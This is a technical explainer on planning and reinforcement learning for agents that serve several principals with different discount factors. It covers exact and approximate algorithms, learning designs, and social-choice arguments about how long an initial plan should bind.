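The algorithm must check that no positive difference will reappear later, and the combined total alone is not enough to do so. Suppose three principals have discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and an action has payoff differences of −1, +5 and −6 for them. At step 0 the total is −2. One step later the third principal's loss has shrunk to 0.6, and the total is −0.9 + 4 − 0.6 = +2.5.

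Bahmani and colleagues therefore add up the differences one principal at a time, starting with the most patient, and check every running sum. In the example the running sums are −1, +4 and −2, and the +4 shows that the action could still become attractive. The algorithm stops when every running sum is zero or negative for every action in every state. They then stay that way. With two principals and current differences $d_1$ and $d_2$, the next total is

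$$\gamma_1d_1+\gamma_2d_2=(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,d_1+\gamma_2\,(d_1+d_2).$$

The right-hand side multiplies the two running sums by nonnegative numbers, so if neither sum is positive, the next total cannot be positive either. The same rearrangement works for any number of principals.

It remains to choose actions for the steps before the stopping point. The algorithm makes a separate copy of every state for each of those steps, which the paper calls unravelling the problem. Each action's reward in a copy is its combined payoff difference at that step. The copies at the stopping point have a value of 0, and the algorithm works backward from there:

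$$E(s,j)=\max_a\Big\{\sum_i\gamma_i^{\,j}\Delta_i(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[E(s',j+1)\big]\Big\}.$$

There is no further discounting, because the differences already include it. Adding $E(s,0)$ to the value of the eventual policy gives the optimum.

### Both methods on work and play

The work objective is the more patient one, and only working is optimal for it, so the eventual policy is to work every day. A single day of play lowers the work objective's value by 0.3, so $\varepsilon_1=0.3$. The play objective's value ranges from 0 to 1.00, so $D_2=1$. The first method finds the first step $n$ at which $(0.5/0.9)^n$ is below 0.3. The powers for $n=1$, 2 and 3 are 0.556, 0.309 and 0.171, so the bound takes effect at step 3.

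From step 3 onward the agent works, which is worth $0.9^3\times3=2.187$ when discounted to the first morning. The table gives the backward calculation for the earlier steps, with every value discounted the same way.

| Step | Value if the agent plays | Value if the agent works | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.312 | 2.430 | Work |
| 1 | 2.680 | 2.700 | Work |
| 0 | 3.200 | 3.000 | Play |

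The second method finishes sooner. Under the eventual policy, the payoff differences for a day of play are −0.3 for the work objective and +0.5 for the play objective, so the running sums at step 0 are −0.3 and +0.2. At step 1 the sums are −0.27 and −0.02, and the algorithm stops. Only step 0 has to be worked out, and playing on that step adds 0.2 to the 3.00 from working every day. Both methods find the same plan and value, 3.20.

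The first bound is later because it is based on the worst case for what a deviation might lead to. It compares the loss from one day of play with the most the play objective could ever gain, as if that one day could lead to endless play. The second method counts only the day's own 0.5, because it counts any further play separately. In the hotel example, however, both methods give step 2, which is exactly when the owners should renovate.

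### How hard the problem is

Bahmani and colleagues proved that the best stationary policy, which uses no counter, is generally harder to find than the best policy with a counter, even though it may be worth less. Deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given total value is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem is NP-hard even with only two principals whose rewards are identical or exactly opposed.

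The proof starts from a logical puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The paper turns this puzzle into a decision problem in which the agent always arrives at a literal, such as x or not-x, and then chooses between two endings. The "true" ending gives both principals a reward of -1 immediately and 1 at every later step, and the "false" ending does the reverse.

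With discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, the better ending depends on when the agent reaches the literal. On routes that begin at a variable, the agent reaches it after two steps, and the "true" ending has a summed value of about −0.003 and the "false" ending +0.003. On routes that begin at a clause, it takes three steps, and the values are +0.006 and −0.006.

A stationary policy has to choose the same ending at a given literal no matter when it arrives. To get the best result on every route, it must mark one literal of each variable false and at least one literal in each clause true, and finding such a marking amounts to solving the puzzle. A counting policy doesn't need such a marking, because it can choose "false" after two steps and "true" after three at the same literal.

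Without the restriction to stationary policies, the algorithm finds the optimum in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This requires the discount factors to be "reasonably spaced". For neighbouring factors $\gamma_i>\gamma_{i+1}$, the number

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_i/\gamma_{i+1}-1}$$

must itself grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For factors of 0.991 and 0.990 it is 990. If an action's gain to the less patient of two such principals is 100 times its cost to the other, the gain takes about 4,560 steps to fade below the cost. That is a lot of steps for such a simple disagreement, but a computer can manage it for a problem of moderate size.

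### Running times

Bahmani and colleagues tested a Python program on randomly generated problems with two actions per state, using a desktop workstation with 8.2 gigabytes of memory.

| What varied | Principals and discount factors | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States, from 2 to 2,000 | Two, with 0.9 and 0.3 | Time grew linearly |
| States, from 3 to 100,000 | Six, with fixed factors | Still tractable, not counting the single-principal solutions |
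| Principals, from 2 to 101, with 30 states | Evenly spaced from 0.99 to 0.05 | Time grew polynomially, roughly in a straight line |
| Ratio of the two factors, from 1.32 to 16, with 30 states | Two | Time fell from about 0.3 to 0.01 seconds |

The result for 100,000 states excludes the time needed to solve the problem for each principal separately. The program used value iteration for this, a standard method that improves its estimates in repeated passes, and on the large problems those passes took most of the time. Any method that starts from the most patient principal's optimum must first compute that optimum, which takes longer the more patient the principal is, because value iteration converges more slowly as the discount factor approaches 1.

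In the last experiment, wider spacing between the discount factors reduced the time, as expected, and it had dropped below 0.02 seconds by a ratio of about 4. But the smallest ratio tested, 1.32, is still a large difference in patience, since factors of 0.99 and 0.9 have a ratio of only 1.1. The experiment with 101 principals came closer to the difficult cases, with neighbouring factors as near as 0.990 and 0.981. Random problems may also be easier than real ones, because the number of steps depends on how lopsided the gains and losses are, and nothing in a random problem makes them especially lopsided.

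### When the discount factors nearly coincide

An appendix to the paper constructs a family of problems in which the two factors get closer as a number $n$ grows:

$$\gamma_1=\frac{n}{2n-1},\qquad \gamma_2=\frac{n+1}{2n+1}.$$

For $n=10$ they are 0.526 and 0.524. A random delay brings the agent to a state where it can stay or leave. Each step of staying gives the first principal a reward of 1 and the second nothing. Leaving immediately gives each principal a reward of 2, and after that only the second principal receives rewards, 2 per step.

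The first principal gets $2+1/(n-1)$ if the agent stays forever and 2 if it leaves. The second principal gets nothing if the agent stays and $4+2/n$ if it leaves. The first principal is slightly more patient, so the eventual policy is to stay, although this principal gains very little from it. At the start, the second principal's gain from leaving exceeds the first principal's loss by a factor of $4n-2-2/n$. (The paper prints $40n$ where its own values give $4n$.) For $n=10$ the factor is 37.8, and each step of delay reduces the factor by less than half a per cent.

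| $n$ | Discount factors | Steps, as printed in the paper | Steps, recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.52632 and 0.52381 | 762 | 761 |
| 100 | 0.50251 and 0.50249 | 120,324 | 120,324 |
| 1,000 | 0.5002501 and 0.5002499 | 165,953,878 | 16,595,388 |

The recalculated column is the logarithm of the initial factor divided by the logarithm of $\gamma_1/\gamma_2$, rounded up. The last printed number is ten times too large, apparently because of an extra digit. Even with the corrected number, writing $n$ with one more digit multiplies the number of steps by more than a hundred, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the input.

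For $n=10$, the best policy is to leave if the agent arrives before step 761 and to stay if it arrives later. The algorithm takes so long because the best policy changes this late, not because the stopping rule is weak.

### Settling for an approximate policy

But getting that change right hardly affects the total discounted reward, because with a discount factor of 0.526, a reward at step 761 counts for about $10^{-212}$ of its value at the start. A designer who will accept a small loss can stop much sooner.

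The simplest method, which Carmon describes, is to find the best policy for a limited number of steps and let the agent do anything after that. The number of steps must be large enough that all later rewards are negligible, so it depends on the most patient principal. Carmon's formula requires 73 steps to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 in the work-and-play example.

It is better to switch to the most patient principal's optimal policy at the limit. That principal then loses nothing from the switch, and the total loss from switching at step $N$ is at most

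$$\sum_{k\ge2}\gamma_k^{N}D_k .$$

For work and play this is $0.5^N$, which falls below 0.01 at step 7. In the family of nearly equal factors, 10 steps are enough for $n=10$, instead of 761, and 9 are enough for $n=1{,}000$, instead of 16.6 million. The method saves less when all the principals are very patient. If the second principal has a factor of 0.99 and its value can vary by 100, the same guarantee takes 917 steps.

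The other possibility is to treat two nearly equal principals as one. Suppose a designer raises one principal's factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma'$, to match another principal's, and finds the best policy for the altered problem. If the first principal's weighted rewards lie between $m$ and $M$, the loss in the true summed value is at most

$$(M-m)\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma'}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

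The alteration changes the weight of a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma'^{\,t}-\gamma^{t}$. It can therefore favour one policy over another by at most $M-m$ times that amount at each step, and summing over the steps gives the bound. Feinberg and He prove in general that values are Lipschitz continuous in the discount factor, so a small change in the factor changes the value by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They use this to estimate the optimal value at a new factor without solving the problem again.

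| Factors merged | $1/(1-\gamma)$ for each | Largest loss per unit of reward range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.524 and 0.526 | 2.10 and 2.11 | 0.011 |
| 0.90 and 0.91 | 10.0 and 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.990 and 0.991 | 100 and 111 | 11 |

Whether two principals are close enough to merge therefore depends on $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly how many steps ahead each looks, rather than on the difference between their discount factors. The pair 0.990 and 0.991 looks closest in the table but has by far the largest possible loss. For $n=10$, the loss from merging is guaranteed to be at most 0.022. The actual loss is below $10^{-212}$, because the merged agent always leaves and the best policy differs only from step 761 onward. If there are no other principals, merging also removes the need for a counter.

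Both approximations measure the loss from the first step, so they guarantee little about an agent that has been running for a long time. If the merged agent reaches the choice only after 2,000 steps, it still leaves. By then the second principal's gain of 4.2 has an accumulated weight of about 0.00007, while the first principal loses 0.11 at full weight. Measured from the first step, this error is negligible, but for the principals at step 2,000 it is an ordinary mistake. If the agent is meant to run for thousands of steps and its later behaviour matters in its own right, the exact policy is worth computing, and with well-spaced factors this takes almost no extra computation.

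## Learning the policy from experience

The exact algorithms need a table of transition probabilities. A household robot usually has no such table, so it has to try actions and observe the results. It can still calculate the accumulated weights, so it only has to learn how its actions change the original state.

Q-learning, a standard method for this situation, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the estimate slightly towards a target, the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Each next state is a single sample from the unknown probabilities, and the updates average over many such samples.

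### One estimate for the combined reward

The simplest design applies Q-learning directly to the augmented state. Write $y$ for the accumulated weights before the action and $y'$ for the weights after it. The target for $Q(s,y,a)$ is

$$\sum_i w_iy_iR_i(s,a)+\gamma_\Sigma\max_{a'}Q(s',y',a').$$

Any standard learning algorithm can use this target, since the augmented problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the work-and-play example, the estimates converge to the exact values, so the agent plays once and then works.

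A single estimate does not show which principal benefits. It also makes small contributions hard to learn. Once an impatient principal's weight has fallen to 0.01, random variation in the patient principal's rewards can easily hide the impatient principal's share of the target.

### One estimate per principal

The alternative is to keep a separate estimate $Q_i$ for each principal, with that principal's own reward and discount factor. The target for $Q_i(s,y,a)$ is

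$$R_i(s,a)+\gamma_i(s,a)\,Q_i(s',y',a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest weighted sum $\sum_i w_iy'_iQ_i(s',y',a^*)$ in the next state. Every principal's target uses the same $a^*$, even if that principal would prefer another action, because the agent will follow only one policy.

To check that this gives the right answer, multiply each target by $w_iy_i$ and add them up. The update rule makes $y_i\gamma_i$ equal to $\gamma_\Sigma y'_i$, so the total is

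$$\sum_i w_iy_iR_i(s,a)+\gamma_\Sigma\sum_i w_iy'_iQ_i(s',y',a^*).$$

This is the same target as in the first design. If both designs store their estimates in a table, start from matching values and use the same learning rate, they make the same choices at every step. With neural networks, their choices can differ because their approximation errors are different.

Separate estimates let the designer see what each principal can expect from the shared policy. They also keep each principal's rewards at their original size during learning, however small that principal's weight has become. The estimates still need the accumulated weights as an input, because the weights determine what the agent will do next. For example, under the best plan, the future is worth 0.50 to the play objective on the first morning and nothing on the second, although the original state is the same on both. Because the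 agent's behavior also depends on the aggregation weights, a designer who changes them has to retrain the estimates.

### Adding up values that cannot all come true

If we train an ordinary Q-learning agent for each principal and add up their Q-values, the sum may include futures that exclude one another, because each agent's values are based on its own principal's favourite action coming next.

Suppose the robot can do a small job now, worth 6 to Alice and 6 to Bob, or walk to the workshop. There it will have time for one job, worth 10 to either Alice or Bob and nothing to the other. Alice's discount factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5, and each has a weight of 1.

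| Plan | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small job now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Workshop, then Alice's job | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Workshop, then Bob's job | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Workshop, with each principal's own best value | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The shortcut estimates a total of 14 for the workshop and sends the robot there, but the robot can get at most 9. It should have done the small job. With a shared next action, both estimates assume Alice's job, and the sum for the workshop is correctly 9.

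This mistake shows up as a forecast that stays above what the agent delivers, however long it trains. The work-and-play example is a poor test for it because the shortcut overestimates both options by 0.50. It gives 3.70 for playing first and 3.50 for working first, so the agent still makes the right choice.

### Implementation errors

Many learning agents save their past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Each saved step should include the accumulated weights that applied when the agent took it and, ideally, each principal's separate reward. If the weights are missing, the agent sees different combined rewards for the same state and action and learns their average. In the work-and-play example, the reward for playing averages 0.311 over the first three days and 0.254 over the first four, while the reward for working is always 0.300. An agent with equally many saved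 steps from each day would therefore always play if trained on three-day episodes and always work if trained on four-day episodes. A prediction error that never disappears, even in a deterministic world, is another sign of this mistake.

The weights don't affect how the world responds, so the agent can also replay a saved step with different weights if it recalculates the combined reward and the next weights to match. This gives it practice with combinations of weights that it rarely encounters.

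The policy also needs the weights as input. In methods that train a separate policy network, a programmer may give the weights to the value estimate but forget to give them to the policy. The policy is then stationary, whatever the value estimate can represent. In a given state, the agent behaves the same way on the first day as on the hundredth, and its total never exceeds that of the best stationary policy.

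Numerical range matters more in learning than in exact calculation, because neural networks handle very large and very small inputs badly. Weights that grow without limit make the training error grow out of control. If all the weights shrink towards zero, the combined rewards shrink too, and the network stops learning from the late steps of each episode. Using the highest individual discount factor or normalising the weights usually prevents both problems. The logarithm of a weight is often a better input than the weight itself. In the work-and-play example, the play objective's weight falls to 0.003 after ten steps, but its logarithm falls by 0.59 at every step. A weight of exactly 0 needs separate treatment because it has no logarithm.

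A less visible error is to rescale the weights without changing the aggregate discount factor to match. Suppose the hotel owners' agent normalises the weights every year but keeps a fixed discount factor of 2/3. The owners' incomes are identical and the weights add up to 1, so the combined reward equals one owner's income. The agent therefore ends up solving the patient owner's problem and renovates immediately, for a total of 13.00 instead of 14.11.

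Finally, the agent should stop changing its policy once the weights have settled. An agent trained on episodes of 200 steps has no experience of step 5,000, and its network may choose arbitrarily there. If it does, an agent that behaves well in tests of the usual length will behave erratically in longer runs. With fixed discount factors, the agent can avoid this as in exact planning, by switching to the most patient principal's stationary policy at some step $N$.

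Even without knowing the transitions, the designer can choose $N$ from the earlier bound on the loss from switching, because from any state a principal can gain at most the range of its weighted rewards divided by $1-\gamma_k$. The bound does not cover learning errors. Freezing the policy with all the weights at 1 would make the agent play forever. If the discount factors depend on the agent's actions, the weights may never settle, so the agent should keep updating them.

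### Experiments with many discount factors

Pitis supports the accumulated-weight scheme with proofs and small numerical examples, but reports no large learning experiment. The related experiments below involve a single agent whose discount function is a mixture of exponentials.

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network with one output for each of several discount factors. The average of $\gamma^t$ over all factors from 0 to 1 is $1/(1+t)$, a hyperbolic discount function, so for any fixed policy the hyperbolic value is an average of exponentially discounted values. The method approximates this average with a weighted sum over a limited set of factors.

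The first test used Pathworld, where an agent makes one choice among several paths. Path $i$ has a reward of $i$ at the end but takes $i^2$ steps, and at each step the agent may die, with a risk that varies between episodes. The weighted sum predicted the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor in the comparison. This advantage depended on assuming the right distribution of risk. When the risk came from a different distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 and 0.266 respectively. Pathworld also cannot reveal any problem with replanning or with separate best policies, because the agent chooses only once.

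The method improved on Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, in 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned with many discount factors and acted on only one did nearly as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the gain came from the extra prediction tasks, which help a network learn a useful description of the game, rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

The experiments also showed a problem with prioritised replay, which trains more often on memories with large prediction errors. An agent with many outputs has many errors for each memory, and using their average to set priorities hurt performance in four of ten games. For an agent with several principals, the error in the weighted sum is a natural alternative, since the sum determines its choices.

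The Atari agent used the same weights at every step, so it had the same flaw as the agent that kept putting off work. *Decoupling Time and Risk* corrects this by multiplying each weight by its discount factor at every step and then normalising. This gives the accumulated weights for a single reward with fixed factors. The paper's agent saves the step count with each memory, gives it to the network, and uses one shared next action in the targets for all ten factors, as in the second design above.

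The paper compares this agent with four others on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game and 40 million frames per run.

| Comparison agent | Receives the step count | Games in which the corrected agent scored higher | Median improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same ten factors, fresh weights at every step | No | 39 | 18.1% |
| Same ten factors, fresh weights at every step | Yes | 33 | 8.0% |
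| Learns ten factors, acts on the largest | No | 36 | 17.0% |
| One factor, 0.99 | No | 40 | 51.3% |

The second row is the most informative because both agents have the same inputs and differ only in how they weight the factors. The improvement there is less than half that in the first row, so much of the original gap may come from access to the step count. The remaining 8 per cent is evidence for updating the weights, though there were only three runs per game and training was a fifth of the usual length. The scores are also game scores with clipped rewards, so they show that the corrected agent learned to play better, but not how close it came to the best plan under its own discount function.

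Using ten discount factors added less than 5 per cent to the training time, so keeping separate estimates for a few principals should add little if they share most of a network.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used a single estimate, like the first design. A simulated investor could spend 100 on an early goal or 150 on a later one worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the agent with hyperbolic discounting bought the early goal in 44 per cent of simulations, compared with 28 per cent for the agent with a constant discount factor of 0.99.

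In all these experiments, every discount factor applies to the same reward. This is true of the hotel owners, whose incomes are identical, but not of work and play. Principals with different rewards can want opposite actions even if they are equally patient, so an error in one principal's estimate can change whose preferred action the agent takes. Their discount factors may also depend on the agent's actions, in which case the agent must track more than the number of steps. Several principals are easier to handle than hyperbolic discounting in one respect, because one estimate per principal represents the weighted sum exactly, whereas ten discount factors only approximate a hyperbolic function.

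### Learning the discount factor itself

Some recent methods learn the discount factors or their weights along with the policy. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) keep one estimate per discount factor, all for the same policy, and train a small network to choose the weights in each state. They tested this method on three grid-world tasks, one after another, in ten training runs. Total reward stayed between 36 and 40 out of a possible 40, but in the last task, about half the runs gave most weight to discount factors that performed worse when used alone.

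In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a discount factor between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. They found that the obvious training method fails when it minimises the error in the agent's value predictions. The discount factor is part of the target, so the network can reduce the error by making the target depend less on the future. In one test the factor became almost the same in every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. A variant that used held-out data settled at 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments.

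They choose the discount factor that makes a one-step forecast match a forecast over several steps, calculated with a separate reference factor. On a simulated walking task, this raised the average reward from 5,371 with a fixed factor to 6,908. On a safety task with the same learning algorithm, the gain from 27.8 to 28.3 was within the variation between runs.

These methods tune the discount factor to get more reward, which is reasonable if nobody has a preference about delay. With several principals, the same training would change whose interests the agent serves. If it lowered Alice's factor because her distant rewards were hard to predict, her weight would shrink faster and the agent would favour Bob, even though neither person's preferences had changed. The designer therefore has to obtain the individual discount factors and aggregation weights from outside the training process. The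 designer can still tune the aggregate discount factor for stable learning, because it cancels out as long as the agent uses the same value in the target and in the weight update.

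## How long the first plan should bind

An agent that carries accumulated weights never reverses its plan, because it keeps using the ranking its principals held at the first step. But a household robot may run for decades, and in that time Alice may change her mind, Bob may move out, and their children may inherit the house. The update rule can't account for any of this, because it only multiplies the previous weights by discount factors.

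The decision-maker at a given step is whoever's preferences hold at that step. In the work-and-play example, each day's decision-maker values the plan from that day onward, with both weights at 1. Playing once and then always working is worth 3.20 to the first decision-maker and 3.00 to every later one. The second would also like a day off, but the agent keeps working because it still follows the first decision-maker's ranking. Bahmani and colleagues' definition of social welfare gives the first decision-maker the same priority, because it adds up values from the starting state only.

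### Why the first plan should bind

Without a binding plan, the agent may put off work forever, and others can exploit it. Suppose the agent resets its weights every morning and correctly predicts that it will play tomorrow. Today it slightly prefers work tomorrow to play tomorrow, so it would pay up to 0.02 for a contract that forces it to work then. The next morning it prefers play, so it would pay up to 0.20 to cancel the contract. Every day, a trader could charge the agent to cancel the old contract and sell it a new one, and the agent would still play every day.

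Binding the planner to the first plan can also be fairer. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share in ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then plans again with the original equal weights, the planner takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, and it would give Bertha little reason to save.

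They also show that a declining weight doesn't necessarily mean a principal has lost standing. The agent makes the same choices if each person's weight stays constant and applies to that person's utility over the whole period, including the past. The impatient twin's weight falls only because, at the start, she values later years less.

The argument is weaker when different people are present at different times. In another example from Millner and Heal, a nation finds oil that will last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Each generation will probably apply its own views, since earlier citizens are no longer there to object. Millner and Heal offer this as a prediction about behaviour and do not claim that it is right. A planner could instead add up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live, which would be time consistent, but the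 living would then have to set aside their own views about how much future generations matter.

### First-period dictatorship

According to Pitis, time consistency in a sense means a first-period dictatorship. Each day's ranking has to match the one before, so the first day's ranking determines everything that follows.

Economists reached a similar conclusion in 1978, when John Ferejohn and Talbot Page studied rules that combine the preferences of infinitely many generations into one ranking. The rule had to work for all possible preferences and follow any preference that every generation shares. Its ranking of two plans could depend only on how the generations rank those two. It also had to be stationary, so that if two plans begin the same way, removing the shared first period does not change their order. Ferejohn and Page proved that any such rule makes the first generation a dictator,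 which means that whenever that generation strictly prefers one plan to another, the rule ranks that plan higher.

They left open whether such a rule exists. Packel (1980) proved in *Impossibility results in the axiomatic theory of intertemporal choice* that it does not. Bossert and Suzumura (2010) give a stronger version of the result in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, and their proof can be illustrated with parks and roads. Odd-numbered generations want a park in their own period, and even-numbered ones want a road. Plan A alternates road, park, road, park, so no generation gets what it wants. Every generation prefers Plan B, which alternates park, road, park, road and gives each of them what it wants.

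Adding a road to the front of both plans moves everything else back by one generation. From the second generation on, everyone gets what they want under the lengthened A, and nobody does under the lengthened B. The first generation gets a road either way, and we can suppose it breaks the tie by hoping the third generation gets its park. Every generation therefore prefers the lengthened A. By stationarity, A must then be better than B, even though every generation prefers B.

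Bossert and Suzumura object that this form of stationarity removes the first generation's period but still counts its preferences. They propose removing both together. If each generation cares only about its own period and the rule must also respect unanimous indifference, only one rule is possible. It follows the first generation's preference, uses the second's only if the first is indifferent, and continues in order of birth.

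These theorems don't apply directly to an agent with accumulated weights, which is time consistent but not stationary. By definition, a time-consistent agent keeps to the plan it preferred in the first period, so weakening Ferejohn and Page's other conditions would not change this.

### Giving every step a say

One remedy is to treat the decision-maker at each step as a separate party and add up all their values, with a positive weight for each. The result is time consistent because a single ranking governs every step. But Pitis points out that if the agent runs forever and values are bounded, then whenever one plan is better than another, a finite group of the earliest decision-makers determines that ranking. The weights must have a finite total for the sum to be finite for all plans, so the weights after a late enough step add up to too little to reverse the ranking. Pitis calls this a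 finite-prefix dictatorship and considers it little better than rule by the first period.

The prefix can be very long, which weakens the objection. If each weight is 1 per cent smaller than the one before, the first 459 decision-makers hold 99 per cent of the total weight. A machine with a finite service life has only finitely many decision-makers, so a designer can weight them all equally.

Equal weights give a sensible plan in the work-and-play example. A reward on a given day counts for that day's decision-maker and, discounted, for all the earlier ones. Summed over these decision-makers, play is worth 0.500, 0.750, 0.875 and 0.938 on the first four days, and work is worth 0.300, 0.570, 0.813 and 1.032. Work is worth more from the fourth day on, so the agent should play for three days and then always work. This plan is worth 3.06 to the first decision-maker, 3.18 to the second, 3.20 to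 the third and 3.00 to everyone after that.

The difficulty is that the designer has to know every later decision-maker's preferences at the start. If preferences change in ways nobody predicted, the agent is still bound by the designer's guesses.

Another remedy is to optimise a long-run average:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V_\pi(s).$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state $s$ under the stationary policy $\pi$, and $V_\pi(s)$ is the summed value from that state. In the work-and-play example, always working is the stationary policy with the highest average.

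Playing on the first day and then always working would raise the first decision-maker's value from 3.00 to 3.20 and leave the value for all later ones at 3.00, so always working is not Pareto-efficient. Allowing policies that count days doesn't solve the problem, because the average is the same under both plans. It would be the same even with a thousand days of play at the start, since no finite number of days affects a long-run average.

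*An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1996) makes both criticisms in general terms. Discounting at any positive rate makes the distant future irrelevant, and long-run averages ignore any finite number of generations. Chichilnisky requires that neither the present nor the future be a dictator, and proves that some complete rankings satisfy both conditions.

A simple ranking of this kind adds the first decision-maker's value to the long-run average. In the work-and-play example, it chooses to play once and then work, which scores highest on both parts. But it can fail to produce a best plan if preferences change. Suppose the first decision-maker wants to work forever after one day of play, while later ones want an occasional day off. Delaying the switch to the later preferences always helps the first decision-maker slightly and never changes the average, so every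 switching date is worse than the next one, but never switching lowers the average.

### Resetting the weights every N steps

Because of discounting, the first decision-maker cares little about the far future. Pitis notes that playing once and then working for 30 days beats the best stationary policy, whatever happens afterwards. By calculation, 25 days of work are enough.

Under N-step commitment, the agent keeps its accumulated weights for $N$ steps and then resets them to 1, so each $N$-step block has its own temporary dictator. In the work-and-play example, the agent plays on the first day of every block and works on the other days. The values below follow from the example's rewards and discount factors.

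| Steps between resets | Value to the first decision-maker in each block | Average over all days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2.98 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 3.01 | 2.78 |
| 30 | 3.19 | 2.93 |

With a block of 8 days or fewer, every decision-maker would be better off if the agent always worked. With 9 or more, the first decision-maker in each block gains from the arrangement, but the others lose a little because another day of play is coming. With $N=30$, the very first decision-maker loses only 0.013 of the possible 3.20.

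The resets are abrupt, however. On the last day of a block the agent follows preferences that are $N-1$ days old, and the next day it ignores them completely. The reset day may also be unrelated to when the principals change their minds.

### Blending old weights with fresh ones

Pitis prefers historical discounting, which mixes in some fresh weight at every step. Write $W_i=w_iy_i$ for principal $i$'s total weight, which starts at $w_i$. The update is

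$$W_i\;\leftarrow\;\eta\,W_i\,\frac{\gamma_i(s,a)}{\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)}+(1-\eta)\,w_i^{\text{new}}.$$

The number $\eta$ (eta) is between 0 and 1, and $w_i^{\text{new}}$ is the aggregation weight that the current decision-maker would choose. With $\eta=1$, this is the original update and the first plan binds forever. With $\eta=0$, the agent starts afresh at every step. (Pitis writes the formula with $y_i$, which then has to stand for the total weight.)

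For a principal whose discount factor equals $\gamma_\Sigma$, the influence of the original weight falls to $\eta^k$ after $k$ steps. It halves in about 7 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9 and in about 34 steps if $\eta$ is 0.98.

Pitis states that any sufficiently high $\eta$ makes the work-and-play agent play once and then work, but doesn't say how high. We can derive the threshold from the formula. Suppose preferences don't change and $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9. The weight on work then stays at 1, and the weight on play, which also starts at 1, changes by

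$$W\;\leftarrow\;\tfrac{5}{9}\eta W+1-\eta.$$

The agent plays whenever $0.5W$ is greater than 0.3, which means whenever $W$ is above 0.6. After the first day, $W$ is $1-\tfrac{4}{9}\eta$, which is below 0.6 only if $\eta$ is above 0.9. After that, $W$ keeps falling towards

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\tfrac{5}{9}\eta},$$

which is below 0.6 only if $\eta$ is above 0.6. There are therefore three cases:

- If $\eta$ is 0.6 or less, the agent never stops playing.
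- If $\eta$ is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays several times and then always works. Above about 0.66 it plays exactly twice, and closer to 0.6 it plays more often.
- If $\eta$ is above 0.9, it plays once and then always works.

With $\eta=0.5$, for example, the agent gives half the weight to its earlier plan and still behaves exactly like an agent with no memory.

### The aggregate discount factor now matters

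With blending, the aggregate discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ no longer cancels out. The update divides the old weights by $\gamma_\Sigma$ but not the fresh ones, so a smaller $\gamma_\Sigma$ makes the old weights larger relative to the fresh weights, and the first plan binds more strongly. The same derivation gives different thresholds for different choices of $\gamma_\Sigma$.

| Aggregate discount factor | Ends up always playing if $\eta$ is below | Plays only once if $\eta$ is above |
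| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Old and fresh weights each normalised to add up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Suppose the designer sets $\eta$ to 0.65. If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9, the agent plays for three days and then always works, which is worth 3.06 to the first decision-maker. If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 1, the agent plays forever, which is worth 1.00. The choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$, which the designer may have made for numerical convenience, therefore determines whether the agent ever works.

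When $\gamma_\Sigma=1$, both weights shrink at first and then settle at different speeds, so the agent can behave oddly near the lower threshold. At $\eta=0.66$, for example, it plays for four days, works for two and then plays forever.

Normalising makes the result depend on the units of each principal's values, so it isn't a neutral solution. If we measure play in units half as large, its daily reward becomes 1 and its aggregation weight becomes 0.5. The preferences stay the same, but the upper threshold moves from 0.875 to 0.885. Pitis leaves the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ open, calls it a normative question, and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

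The choice also affects whether Pitis is right that historical discounting is Pareto efficient and optimises the long-run average in the limit. In the work-and-play example with $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$, both claims hold when $\eta$ is high. But when $\eta$ is below 0.6, the agent always plays, even though every decision-maker would be better off if it always worked.

The claim about averages also fails in a variant where a day of play earns 2 instead of 0.5. Always playing then has the higher average, 4.00 against 3.00. When $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9 and $\eta$ is 0.98, the weight on play falls to about 0.04, and the agent ends up always working. When $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 1 and $\eta$ is the same, it eventually plays every day.

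### When preferences change

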